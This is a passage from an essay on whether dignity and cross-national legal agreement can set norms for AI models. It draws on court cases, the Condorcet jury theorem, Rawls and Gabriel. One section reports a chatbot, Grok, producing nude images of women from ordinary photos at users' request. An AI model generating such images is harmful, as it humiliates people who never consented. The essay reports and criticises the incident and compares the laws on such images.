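
Canada's experience suggests that dignity is hard to use as a legal test. For some years, when its Supreme Court decided whether a law discriminated against someone, it asked whether the law demeaned that person's dignity. In 2008 the court moved away from this test, calling dignity "an abstract and subjective notion" that had become an extra burden on people bringing equality claims.

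Horák (2022), in *Human Dignity in Legal Argumentation*, offers one reason why agreement on dignity can fail to settle a case. If dignity is the source of all human rights, it supports the rights on both sides of a dispute. For example, a newspaper that wants to print an old conviction and the person who wants to hide it can both appeal to dignity, so a judge needs another reason to choose between them.

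Carozza (2008), replying to McCrudden, argues that the core has more content than this suggests. It rules out torture, disappearances and killings by state agents, which matter more to people in many countries than the disputes about dying that occupy courts in rich ones. Carozza adds that a general principle can have several correct applications. For example, two countries might both respect the dignity of the poor, one by giving them cash and the other by giving them housing.

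This seems right about the worst requests a model receives. A model that accepted the core would refuse to help an interrogator plan torture in any country. But the German and Mexican rulings on abortion are harder to see as two good ways of applying one principle, since supporters of each could say that the other court had neglected someone's dignity. Carozza largely accepts McCrudden's more modest conclusion that judges share the concept of dignity but not a full account of what it requires.

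Daly and May are more optimistic. They find "remarkable consensus" in the cases and note that nearly all the recent same-sex marriage rulings that rely on dignity support a right to marry. But they say they deliberately over-sampled opinions that take dignity seriously. People who claim a violation of their dignity win almost every case in the book, which doesn't happen in real life, so we can't tell from the collection how far the world's courts agree.

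The philosopher Jeremy Waldron tried to define dignity more precisely in his 2009 Tanner Lectures. Dignity once went with rank, so a king had one kind and a bishop another. Waldron thinks the modern idea keeps this connection but gives everyone the same high rank. He calls this an "upwards equalization of rank" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), in which everyone gets some of the respect once reserved for the nobility. For instance, English judges once held that creditors couldn't have a countess arrested for debt. Today the ICCPR forbids imprisoning anyone merely because they can't fulfil a contract.

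Waldron's account explains why humiliation is wrong even when it causes no injury. A court can also use it to ask whether an official treated someone as an inferior. But high rank has always come with restrictions. A bishop who danced for money would have lost his post, even if he danced willingly. If everyone now has a high rank, it remains unclear whether they may choose to behave in ways that others find beneath it.

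### When people consent

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned money from 1991 by letting customers at discotheques throw him onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these events. A local court overturned the ban because nothing suggested the event would cause a disturbance, but France's highest administrative court restored it in 1995. The court held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor could ban the show even if it caused no trouble locally.

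Wackenheim complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which decided the case in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002). He argued that there was no other work for people like him in France and that dignity consists in having a job. France replied that his personal interests shouldn't override the basic respect due to his whole community. The committee considered only whether the ban was discriminatory. It ruled for France because only people with dwarfism could be thrown in this way, and because the ban protected public order, including dignity.

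The ruling allows France to ban the shows but doesn't require other countries to do so. It also doesn't answer Wackenheim convincingly. If the show led spectators to see people with dwarfism as objects of fun, it could have harmed others who had never agreed to it, which would be a reason to stop it. But showing this would take evidence about the spectators, and France's highest administrative court didn't ask for any.

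German judges applied similar reasoning to laser tag, though nobody in the game was humiliating anyone. In 1994 a company called Omega opened a laser-tag hall in Bonn, where players shot at sensors on each other's jackets. The city banned games of "playing at killing" people. Germany's Federal Administrative Court thought that the game affronted human dignity by encouraging players to deny the respect every person deserves, and that people can't waive such a principle for entertainment. A British company lawfully supplied the same game in the United Kingdom, according to the judgment reproduced in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*.

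Omega argued that the ban interfered with its right to buy services from another EU country. In 2004 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Germany could keep the ban, which covered only the version with human targets. It held that a country may restrict trade to protect dignity even if other member states don't share its view of how to protect it. All the member states were committed to human dignity, but the game was legal in Manchester and banned in Bonn.

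Judges drew a much more definite conclusion from dignity in a case about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law allowing its air force to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down because the state would be killing innocent passengers to save others, and so treating them as "mere objects" (*Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void*, 2006). It made no difference to the judges that the passengers would probably die anyway. They also dismissed as "an unrealistic fiction" the idea that people who board a plane consent to its being shot down if it is hijacked.

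The court found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because holding people responsible for what they choose to do treats them as persons. It still struck down the whole provision because the federal government lacked the power to use military weapons in this way.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal reached a similar result in 2008, which is some evidence that courts outside Germany accept the principle. Russian law differs. The constitution bars any justification for diminishing a person's dignity, yet a law of March 2006 lets the armed forces destroy a hijacked plane to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who supports that law can still believe that the passengers and the people on the ground have equal worth. The German answer depends on the further view that a state may never kill innocent people to save others.

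Courts sometimes use dignity to protect a person's choice and sometimes to overrule it, even within one country. South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down laws against gay sex in 1998, partly because they violated gay men's dignity. In 2002 it upheld the criminal ban on prostitution, and two of its judges wrote that sex workers diminish their own dignity by selling sex. Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on dignity in 2020 to strike down a ban on organized help with suicide. German administrative judges had earlier held, under the same constitution, that women in peep shows could not waive their dignity by agreeing to perform.

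An instruction to "respect human dignity" would therefore leave a model without an answer in many cases. If a man with dwarfism asked for a poster advertising his act as a human cannonball, the model could write it on the grounds that the choice is his or refuse on the grounds that the act might degrade him, and it could cite a court in support of either decision.

### Sexual images that nobody agreed to

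The request "Undress the woman in this photo" is different, since the woman presumably hasn't agreed to it. A court that ties dignity to choice and one that lets dignity override choice could both condemn the image. In January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok, while Britain's media regulator opened an investigation and the European Commission considered whether X had broken EU law.

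Several governments have now passed laws on such images. The table compares their main rules on images of adults.

| | Making the image | Sharing it | Offering the tool | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Take It Down Act (2025) | Not an offence under this act | Up to two years in prison | Not an offence under this act | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
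| European Union | Not an offence under the 2024 directive unless the maker also publishes the image | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | A ban agreed in May 2026 applies from 2 December 2026 | Platforms must act on reports of illegal images; AI developers must take reasonable precautions |
| England and Wales | A crime since February 2026 | A crime since January 2024 | The Crime and Policing Act 2026 targets tools designed for this purpose | Platforms must reduce the risk of such images and remove them |
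| South Korea | Up to seven years in prison | Up to seven years in prison | No separate offence in the sexual crimes statute | Platforms must remove reported images |

Other countries have different rules. China's civil code forbids using technology to fake a person's likeness, whether or not the result is sexual. Australia's federal offence covers sending a sexual deepfake but not making one, although some states also criminalise making one. India gives platforms two hours to remove intimate images after a complaint. Many countries still have no specific law and rely on older offences such as obscenity, harassment or defamation.

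Suppose a man uploads an ordinary photo of a colleague, asks an AI model to make her appear nude, and keeps the result on his phone. In Seoul he has committed a crime. In 2024 South Korea removed the need to prove that the maker intended to share the image, and made it an offence even to possess or view one. In London he has also committed a crime, unless he reasonably believed that she consented or had some other reasonable excuse. In Ohio he hasn't broken the federal Take It Down Act, though state law may be stricter. He would break the Act if he threatened her with the image or posted it online to humiliate her.

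The EU directive wouldn't apply to him until he made the picture public. Even then it might not cover a nude standing still, because it applies to fake images that show a person in "sexually explicit activities". The American act covers fakes that show nudity or sexual conduct and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real image, while English law can cover a picture of someone in underwear. South Korea's test is whether the image could arouse sexual desire or cause shame, which leaves more to the judge.

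The developer's position is less settled than the user's. A general image editor isn't designed for undressing people, so the English offence aimed at tools might not apply to the company behind it. The EU's new ban is broader, covering both systems intended for making these images and systems released without reasonable measures to prevent them. Under the Take It Down Act, a company that only produced the image and gave it to the user would have no duty to refuse. California lets victims sue people who create and disclose such images, and since 2026 it has also allowed lawsuits against some businesses that keep deepfake pornography sites running.

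There is wide and growing agreement that sharing the image is wrong, less agreement about making it, and least about who must stop a model from producing it. A developer can still train its model to refuse to make the image in every country, because a strict rule does almost as little harm here as it does with sexual images of children. If the model complies by mistake, the woman may never be able to remove every copy.

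Refusing every sexual image would also stop an adult who sells erotic pictures of herself from editing one. English law allows this because she consents, and the Take It Down Act doesn't forbid it either. But Indonesia and Malaysia, the first countries to restrict Grok, also ban pornography made with everyone's consent, so their agreement with Britain about the colleague's photo doesn't extend to this one. A developer that wanted to let adults edit their own pictures would also need a way to check who is in the photo, since a man who had taken his colleague's picture could claim to be her.

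## Is agreement among legal systems evidence that a norm is right?

Nearly every country forbids sexual images of children, but a developer doesn't need to count statutes to know that the ban is right. A count would be more useful on questions where the developer's staff are unsure, if a norm is more likely to be correct when many separate lawmakers have settled on it.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Law of Other States* (2006). Courts in one American state often look at how other states have handled a problem, and Posner and Sunstein asked why a court should expect to learn anything from this. They answered with the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

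### The jury theorem

Suppose a group of n members votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member votes independently and has the same chance p of being right. The chance that exactly k members are right is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

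If three members each have a probability p = 0.55 of being right, the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 per cent if p is above one half and zero if p is below it.

To apply this to law, treat each legal system as a voter that either has a norm or lacks it. Posner and Sunstein set three conditions:

- The law must express a real judgment about the question. A parliament that passes a privacy law to win access to European data has judged that the trade is valuable, which says little about privacy.
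- The states must be relevantly similar. Water rationing may be right for every desert country and still be wrong for Ireland.
- Each state must have judged independently, without just following the others.

Lawmakers must also be right more often than wrong. Posner and Sunstein's follow-up article, *On Learning from Others* (2007), cautions about systematically biased courts. The table shows how much the strength of agreement as evidence depends on independence and on *p*.

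| Legal systems | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101, all independent | 0.55 | About 84% |
| 101, descended from five independent originals | 0.55 | About 59% |
| 101, all independent | 0.45 | About 16% |

The second row assumes that the five originals have about the same number of descendants. If one of them produced 60 of the 101 laws, the majority would be right only when that original was right, which is 55 per cent of the time.

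Real legal systems rarely divide into neat families, so a measure of partial dependence is useful. Let r be the correlation between any two systems' judgments, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match. The effective sample size is the number of independent systems that would carry about as much information as the n actual ones, and it equals n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.2, 101 systems count as 101/21, or about five. Adding more countries barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, which is five in this case.

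The formula is an approximation. It gives the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much as the actual group's, but two groups with the same r can still differ in how often their majorities are right. Researchers would also struggle to measure r, because they would first need to know which laws were correct.

The size of the majority matters too. Suppose both answers seemed equally likely at the start, and 101 independent systems with p = 0.55 split 60 to 41. The majority's answer is then about 98 per cent likely to be right. With p = 0.45, the same split makes it about 98 per cent likely to be wrong. Under the favourable assumptions, the fact that 160 countries make defamation a crime would be almost conclusive evidence that it should be one. Anyone who sides with the UN Human Rights Committee on this therefore has to reject at least one of those assumptions.

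### How much is a copied law worth?

Independence is the condition of the jury theorem that legal systems most obviously fail, because many borrow law from a former colonizer, a neighbour or the European Union. *Courts of Many Minds* (2011) applies the theorem to courts that influence one another in sequence. A simple model shows how serious this lack of independence can be.

Suppose countries legislate one at a time. Each forms its own view, with a 0.55 chance of being right, and can see what earlier countries did. Once one side is two countries ahead, a country that privately favours the other side has reason to think it is mistaken, so it goes along. Every later country is in the same position and does the same. Economists call this an information cascade. The chance that the countries settle on the right side is 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60 per cent, whether there are fifty of them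 or five hundred.

Someone who treats legal agreement as evidence can reply that copying a law often involves judging it. A legislature that studies and debates a foreign law before adopting it has concluded that the law is good. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but only if the legislature might have rejected the law.

Suppose that legislatures considering a foreign rule adopt it 90 per cent of the time if it is right and 80 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Each adoption then multiplies the odds that the rule is right by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. An independent judgment that is right 55 per cent of the time (p = 0.55) multiplies them by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so an adoption carries a little over half as much weight. An adoption carries no weight if the legislature would have adopted the rule whether it was right or wrong, for example to secure a trade deal.

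In the same example, a refusal halves the odds that the rule is right, which makes it far more informative than an adoption. A researcher should therefore look for countries that considered a rule and rejected it. Changes to the copied text are also useful evidence. Countries that borrow from the GDPR take different parts of it, which suggests that some of them are choosing. The parts that nearly all of them keep deserve more weight than the parts they often drop. Later adopters may also know how the rule worked in practice, which the first country could not have known when it adopted the rule.

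### Law as a shared body of knowledge

In response to *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), Waldron developed a different argument for consulting other countries' laws. Christopher Simmons was seventeen when he murdered a woman in Missouri in 1993, and a jury sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of eighteen violates the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishments".

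The majority relied mainly on American law and on its own view of how blameworthy young offenders are, but added that the United States was the only country that still officially allowed the practice. It wrote that world opinion did not control the result but did offer "respected and significant confirmation" of it. American judges had looked abroad before. *The Controversial Status of International and Comparative Law in the United States* (2010) lists earlier cases on subjects from slavery to compulsory vaccination.

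In *Foreign Law and the Modern Ius Gentium* (2005), Waldron complained that none of the judges had explained why foreign law should count. He found an explanation in Roman law. Foreigners in Rome couldn't use the law reserved for citizens, so the Romans applied rules they thought they shared with neighbouring peoples. They called these rules *ius gentium*, the law of nations, and at first regarded them as makeshift. Waldron uses the phrase for the answers that legal systems share on ordinary problems of contract, property and crime.

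One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The will was valid, but the New York court refused to let him profit from his crime. It appealed to principles found in the "universal law administered in all civilized countries".

Waldron compares such principles to an established body of scientific findings. If a new disease appeared in the United States, health officials would be foolish not to look at what had worked in other countries and ask whether local conditions made a difference. Scientific and legal consensus can both be wrong, but it isn't sensible to ignore either. Waldron thinks the law of nations should guide judges on open questions but not override a country's own law. His later book, *Partly Laws Common to All Mankind* (2012), distinguishes the law of nations from natural law,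 which reason is supposed to discover without consulting any statute.

Waldron thinks legal consensus can gain strength as scientific consensus does, when people build on and check each other's work. A result that several laboratories have checked is more reliable than one that nobody has checked. In Condorcet's jury theorem, by contrast, jurors' votes become less informative as the jurors influence one another. On Waldron's view, the weight of legal consensus depends on whether lawmakers have actually checked the rule.

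Experience sometimes exposes bad legal rules, much as it exposes bad scientific theories. If a rule about keeping personal data accurate produced absurd results, companies would complain, courts would hear disputes, and legislatures could amend it. But a scientific prediction can fail even if every scientist believes it, and it's hard to say what would count as a failed prediction for the claim that a punishment is cruel or that a joke about a king is disrespectful. The analogy with science works best where people already agree on what a rule is for.

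### The objections to *Roper*

The law professor Ernest Young objected in *Foreign Law and the Denominator Problem* (2005) that the US Supreme Court in *Roper v. Simmons* had counted "noses" instead of examining reasons. A judge can learn from a foreign decision if its reasoning is persuasive, but the *Roper* majority said little about why other countries had abolished the juvenile death penalty, beyond remarking that young people are emotionally unstable, which it already believed.

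States' reasons for adopting a law also affect how much their agreement counts as evidence. Young points out that European opposition to the death penalty grew partly out of its abuse by autocratic governments, and that the European Union made abolition a condition of joining. A state that abolished the penalty to join the EU may not have judged it unjust. Polls also suggest that European governments abolished the death penalty despite broad public support for it, so the laws were poor evidence of what Europeans accepted.

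This criticism weakens the court's position more than Waldron's, because Young himself says that the court didn't use Waldron's method, and Waldron doubted that it had.

Young's other objection concerns which jurisdictions to count. Thirty of the fifty American states prohibited the juvenile death penalty, but twelve of those had no death penalty for anyone. Of the 38 states with the death penalty, only 18 exempted juveniles. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, compared counting the twelve to asking the Amish which electric car they prefer. When the majority compared countries instead of states, the United States counted as a single outlier, even though its states were divided. The same practice could therefore look normal or aberrant depending on which group the court chose for comparison.

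Waldron accepts that judges must be selective about which legal systems they consult. Courts needn't give weight to the laws of a tyranny, just as health officials wouldn't rely on a disreputable laboratory. But he also cites an awkward precedent, *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygamy partly because the nations of northern and western Europe had always found the practice "odious". The court got this consensus by leaving out the countries that disagreed, dismissing polygamy there as a feature of Asian and African life.

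Waldron says judges should choose the relevant countries through *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. A judge's sense of justice helps decide which countries to trust, and the judge can then revise that sense in light of what those countries do. This is reasonable, but it risks the same circularity as a count of speech laws that leaves out countries with little free expression. A developer would do better to fix its criteria in advance, such as requiring independent courts, and accept whatever the countries that meet them agree on.

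Scalia accused the majority of using foreign law only when it agreed with their own thinking, which he called "sophistry". American law on abortion and on the separation of church and state was then far from the international norm, and the court showed no interest in bringing it into line. Scalia also said that the majority had examined what American states did in practice but had accepted what other governments said they did.

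He also argued that foreign legislators had faced a different question. He suspected that most countries with the death penalty made it mandatory for some crimes and so needed a fixed rule to spare juveniles, whereas an American jury could already spare a defendant because of his youth. His argument relies on Posner and Sunstein's condition about similar states, which also applies to chatbots. For example, a country that bans newspapers from naming a former offender hasn't decided what a model should tell one curious neighbour.

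Justice Sandra Day O'Connor also dissented, but according to Stanford CIS's *Justice O'Connor the Internationalist* (2005), she rejected Scalia's view that foreign law was irrelevant. She dissented because she found no American consensus against the penalty, and she did not think an international consensus was enough to make it unconstitutional.

### Norms that nearly every country once shared

Legal systems have agreed on terrible things. Waldron notes that slavery was part of the law of nations in the ancient world, even though people thought it contrary to the law of nature. In the eighteenth century, the laws of the European empires, the Ottoman Empire and China still allowed slavery.

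The US Supreme Court faced this conflict in *The Antelope* (1825), a case about a ship that an American patrol had seized with about 280 African captives on board. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, but held that it didn't violate the law of nations, because so many nations had practised and permitted it. The court allowed Spanish claimants to take some of the captives as their property.

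The law also placed wives under their husbands' authority almost everywhere. For centuries, a married woman in England generally couldn't make a contract in her own name. The French civil code of 1804 required wives to obey their husbands, and other countries in Europe and Latin America copied much of that code. The law of imperial China also subordinated wives, independently of English and French law.

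So legal systems can all make the same mistake without copying one another. The people who wrote these laws were nearly all men, and many profited from slavery or from their wives' property. A shared interest can correlate the judgments even of countries that have no contact. It can also push p below one half, in which case each additional legal system makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

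A defender can fairly answer that old agreements weren't always mistaken. Legal systems have long punished murder, theft and lying under oath, and few people think they were wrong to. Doctors' past agreement on bloodletting is no reason to ignore doctors today. Modern lawmakers may also be better judges than their predecessors, because women and the descendants of enslaved people can now vote in most countries.

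These replies are good, but they rely on moral judgments that don't come from counting laws. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Moving from "most legal systems agree on this norm" to "this norm is right" requires the premise that lawmakers tend to be right about questions of this kind. To test that premise, we have to compare their record with some answers we already trust, and by that standard they did well on murder but badly on slavery.

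That record suggests giving less weight to agreement when a norm benefits the people who made it at the expense of people who had no say, as laws against insulting rulers do. Agreement is stronger evidence when a norm restrains its makers, as a ban on torture does, though a government gives up little by adopting a ban it doesn't intend to keep. The laws against sharing fake nude images also do fairly well on this test, since legislators gain little from them personally and the victims can campaign and vote.

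Even when agreement among legal systems is good evidence that a norm is right, people who reject the norm may be correct. Waldron observes that some people who reject an established view are cranks, while others eventually bring about progress. A model trained in 1750 to follow norms that most legal systems shared would have helped owners recover runaway slaves, and it might have refused to help write a pamphlet against slavery. A developer that trains a model to follow a widely shared norm today should therefore let the model help people argue against that norm. Otherwise, if legislators in many countries used the model to draft their laws, those laws would become more alike, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

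## Is legal agreement an overlapping consensus?

A developer who doubts that widely shared laws are right may still have a reason to use them if people with different values can all accept them. The most demanding form of such acceptance is the *overlapping consensus*, which the American philosopher John Rawls developed in the 1980s and made central to *Political Liberalism* (1993).

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) began with the fact that people in free societies don't come to agree about God, morality or the purpose of life. A government could make them agree only by force, yet they have to live under the same laws. He proposed that they look for principles of justice that each group can support from within its own outlook. In his example, three groups of citizens all support the basic liberties. The first has a religious faith that itself teaches toleration. The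 second follows Kant or Mill and values autonomy or individuality. The third has no complete moral theory, but thinks these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* illustrates overlapping consensus with the Catholic Church. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, and based that right on a human dignity known through reason and the word of God. An atheist can't accept the appeal to God's word but can support the same right for other moral reasons.

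A *modus vivendi* is a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. Where neither side could win, they might tolerate each other, but either would have stopped once it was strong enough to suppress the other. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the principles for moral reasons, so it would go on supporting them even if it came to dominate the country.

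A constitutional consensus falls between the two. The philosopher Kurt Baier argued in 1989 that Americans don't agree on principles of justice but do agree on how to make laws and settle disputes. According to *Constitutional consensus* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, Baier thought people valued these procedures for their own sake, unlike parties to a truce. Rawls later used the term for a stage at which political rivals accept elections and some basic rights but disagree about how far those rights extend and what justifies them.

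A country's laws can't show which of these it has, because they don't record why people go along with them. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), Bajgar and Horenovsky observe that countries give different religious, ethical or political justifications for many of the same legal protections, and conclude that these protections form an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. They may be right about some, such as the protection against torture. But similar laws could also result from a truce, imitation, or promises that governments don't intend to keep.

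Signing a treaty doesn't show that a government is morally committed to its terms. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with conflicting interests. Human rights treaties don't quite fit that description, since one government gains little when another stops torturing its own citizens. But a government can sign a human rights treaty without any moral commitment if it expects nobody to enforce it.

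Laws can help produce a consensus that didn't exist when legislators passed them. Rawls thought toleration in Europe began as a reluctant truce and gradually won real support. Most people hold their religious and moral views loosely enough to come to value a political arrangement first, and adjust those views later if they notice a conflict. The death penalty in Britain may be an example. Most people supported hanging for murder when Parliament ended it in the 1960s. In the British Social Attitudes survey, support for the death penalty fell from 75 per cent in 1986 to 48 per cent in 2014. The law may not have caused this change, but a developer who asked the British public in 1965 would have learned little about what it would later accept.

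Britain also kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, but its companies still wanted personal data to flow freely from Europe. Since Britain still had this commercial reason for the law, keeping it doesn't necessarily show that Britain had come to support the law for its own sake.

### What non-liberal societies could accept

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked what principles liberal democracies could share with societies that are not liberal. He imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. Other religions can practise without fear, and the government consults every group and has to answer objections. Rawls called such a society "decent" and thought it could accept a short list of human rights:

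- life, including security and the means of subsistence
- freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupations
- enough liberty of conscience to protect religion and thought, though not necessarily equal liberty for every religion
- personal property
- the treatment of similar cases alike under the law

The list leaves out democratic voting rights and full freedom of speech. Rawls thought that roughly articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration were human rights proper. That range includes the ban on torture and the protection of privacy, but not freedom of expression, which is in article 19. A developer who used his list as a common minimum would have a firm reason to make its model refuse to help a torturer, but no clear reason to have it write the flyer mocking the king. Kazanistan's government must listen to dissent, but perhaps it could still punish ridicule.

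Rawls kept the list short partly because a government that violates these rights can't object if other countries condemn it, impose sanctions or, in grave cases, intervene by force. People can reasonably want an AI model to respect more rights than they would go to war over.

Liberal critics, including the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, objected that Rawls tolerated decent governments at the expense of dissenters living under them. For example, a Christian who wants to be prime minister of Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined Muslim society, hasn't agreed to the rule that excludes her. Rawls reached his list of human rights by asking what representatives of decent societies would have reason to accept, rather than by surveying people or comparing statutes. Agreement among legal systems therefore can't confirm that his answer was right.

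### Weaker kinds of agreement

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor adapted Rawls's idea in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), written for a workshop in Bangkok. He imagined countries and religions agreeing on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why those norms were right. He quoted the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote in 1949, soon after the UN adopted the Universal Declaration, that he was certain only his own justification for human rights had a firm foundation in truth. Maritain could still agree on the practical conclusions with people who were equally certain of an opposing justification.

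Taylor doesn't assume that everyone would express these norms as rights. "It is wrong to kill me" and "I have a right to life" both condemn murder, but a right is something I can help to enforce and, in principle, waive. Taylor traces the central place of such rights to European law and philosophy. A society might accept the norm against killing without accepting the individualism that often comes with the language of rights.

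In the 1999 version of the essay, Taylor used Thailand as an example. Some reform-minded Thai Buddhists based their support for human rights on the principle of non-violence. The king's moral prestige had also helped end military violence in 1973 and 1992, much as a court enforcing a bill of rights might elsewhere. But the reason behind a norm can matter when a new case comes up. A Thai royalist might oppose shooting protesters out of respect for the king's wishes, and a Canadian liberal might oppose it out of respect for individual rights. These reasons lead them to opposite conclusions about the flyer.

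*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes *incompletely theorized agreements*, which require even less agreement about reasons. In these agreements, people accept a rule or result without settling the theory behind it. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species when some care about nature for its own sake, others about stable ecosystems, and others about medicines that scientists might discover.

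Such agreements can be very general or very specific. Most people think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Sunstein observes that the new constitutions of Eastern Europe contained many abstract promises, whose meaning people then disputed. People can also agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense and that Jones broke it, without a theory of punishment. Sunstein thinks courts rely on specific agreements because judges hold different views and have many cases to decide quickly. He notes that Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree about particulars.

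| Kind of agreement | What people share | How far similar laws are evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Modus vivendi | Terms that suit each side for now | Good evidence of the terms, weaker evidence of the motives |
| Constitutional consensus | Procedures for making laws and settling disputes | Weak evidence, since people may obey procedures they don't value |
| Overlapping consensus | Principles of justice that each group supports for its own moral reasons | Very weak evidence without information about those reasons |
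| Taylor's unforced consensus | Norms of conduct, with different justifications | Good evidence that the norm is widespread, but not that people accept it freely |
| Sunstein's agreement on outcomes | Results in particular cases, with narrow reasons | Good evidence about lawmakers and judges, if they reach the same results |

Legal convergence is therefore most useful as evidence of agreement on outcomes. A developer can rely on the near-universal ban on sexual images of children, for example, without knowing whether each government would give the same reason for it.

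### How the idea entered AI ethics

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought Rawls's idea into the debate about AI alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers shouldn't look for the true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if they found it, they couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument, so they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gabriel argued that they should instead look for a fair way to choose principles, and he considered three such ways.

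One approach is to look for a global overlapping consensus, with human rights as the main candidate. Writers have defended human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian starting points. Gabriel preferred global principles to purely domestic ones because some domestic principles are oppressive, disagreements between groups can lead to conflict, and developers may find it hard to divide advanced AI along national borders. But rights against interference, which have wide support, leave many choices open, and rights to goods such as health care, which give developers more guidance, have less support.

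Gabriel also considered whether existing codes of AI ethics showed a consensus. In a 2019 review of 84 documents, Anna Jobin and colleagues found that the codes converged on five principles, including privacy and fairness, but differed on what these meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". People from different cultures would have to help develop the principles, which would need to give concrete guidance and still have support once people had seen them in practice.

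Another approach uses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. They might also want it to benefit the worst-off. Someone who might turn out to be the woman in the photo would surely want a model to refuse to undress her. It's harder to predict what people would choose in the case of the neighbour's conviction, since they might be the neighbour or a parent looking for a babysitter. This approach can settle some cases without counting laws, but people may disagree about what they would choose behind the veil.

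Gabriel's third approach was to combine people's actual views by a fair procedure, using *social choice theory*, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy a few modest requirements all at once. Each person's own preferences are also often inconsistent. Developers could avoid constant calculation by letting people discuss and vote on principles, but they would still have to decide who could vote.

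Prabhakaran and colleagues, including Gabriel, returned to human rights in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They described human rights as a "morality of the depths", a set of especially important claims with widespread support. They thought respect for these claims was necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, and Kolt and colleagues later described the law in much the same way.

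Gabriel's later work relies less on existing agreement. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticize two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several people, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's actions to all of them. They propose taking principles from fair processes that consider those people's claims. In the photo example, the user has some claim to the model's help, but the woman has a much stronger claim not to be humiliated.

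Other researchers are studying what fair treatment requires when people's claims differ in strength. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk building on Gabriel's 2020 article, suggests respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This might help with the neighbour, since a parent hiring a babysitter has a stronger claim to know about a conviction than someone who is just curious. Gabriel and Franklin's *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* discusses an approach in which an AI system approximates the agreement that the people affected would reach, and suggests modifying it to make impartial deliberation central.

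On these views, laws can help a developer see how earlier lawmakers weighed people's claims, but a norm gets its authority from a fair process, not from the number of countries that share it. A fair process seems a better basis for a shared target than a count of statutes. But someone still has to design the process and decide whose claims matter, and if a company does this alone, its staff keep much of the discretion that legal alignment was meant to reduce.

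### Do governments speak for their people?

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls deliberately wrote about "peoples" instead of states. He thought a state pursues its own interests, while a people has a moral character and will accept fair terms even when they require some sacrifice. But states make the treaties and statutes that researchers count. Agreement among states is evidence of what their populations accept only if the states represent those populations reasonably well.

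The debate over "Asian values" in the 1990s shows how far a government and its critics can differ. Asian governments met in Bangkok in 1993 to prepare for a UN conference on human rights. In their Bangkok Declaration, they accepted that human rights are universal but called on countries to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences in history, culture and religion. Lee Kuan Yew, who had been Singapore's prime minister for three decades, became the best-known defender of a similar view. Taylor reports that Lee and his sympathizers saw Western legal culture as dangerously individualistic and destructive of community.

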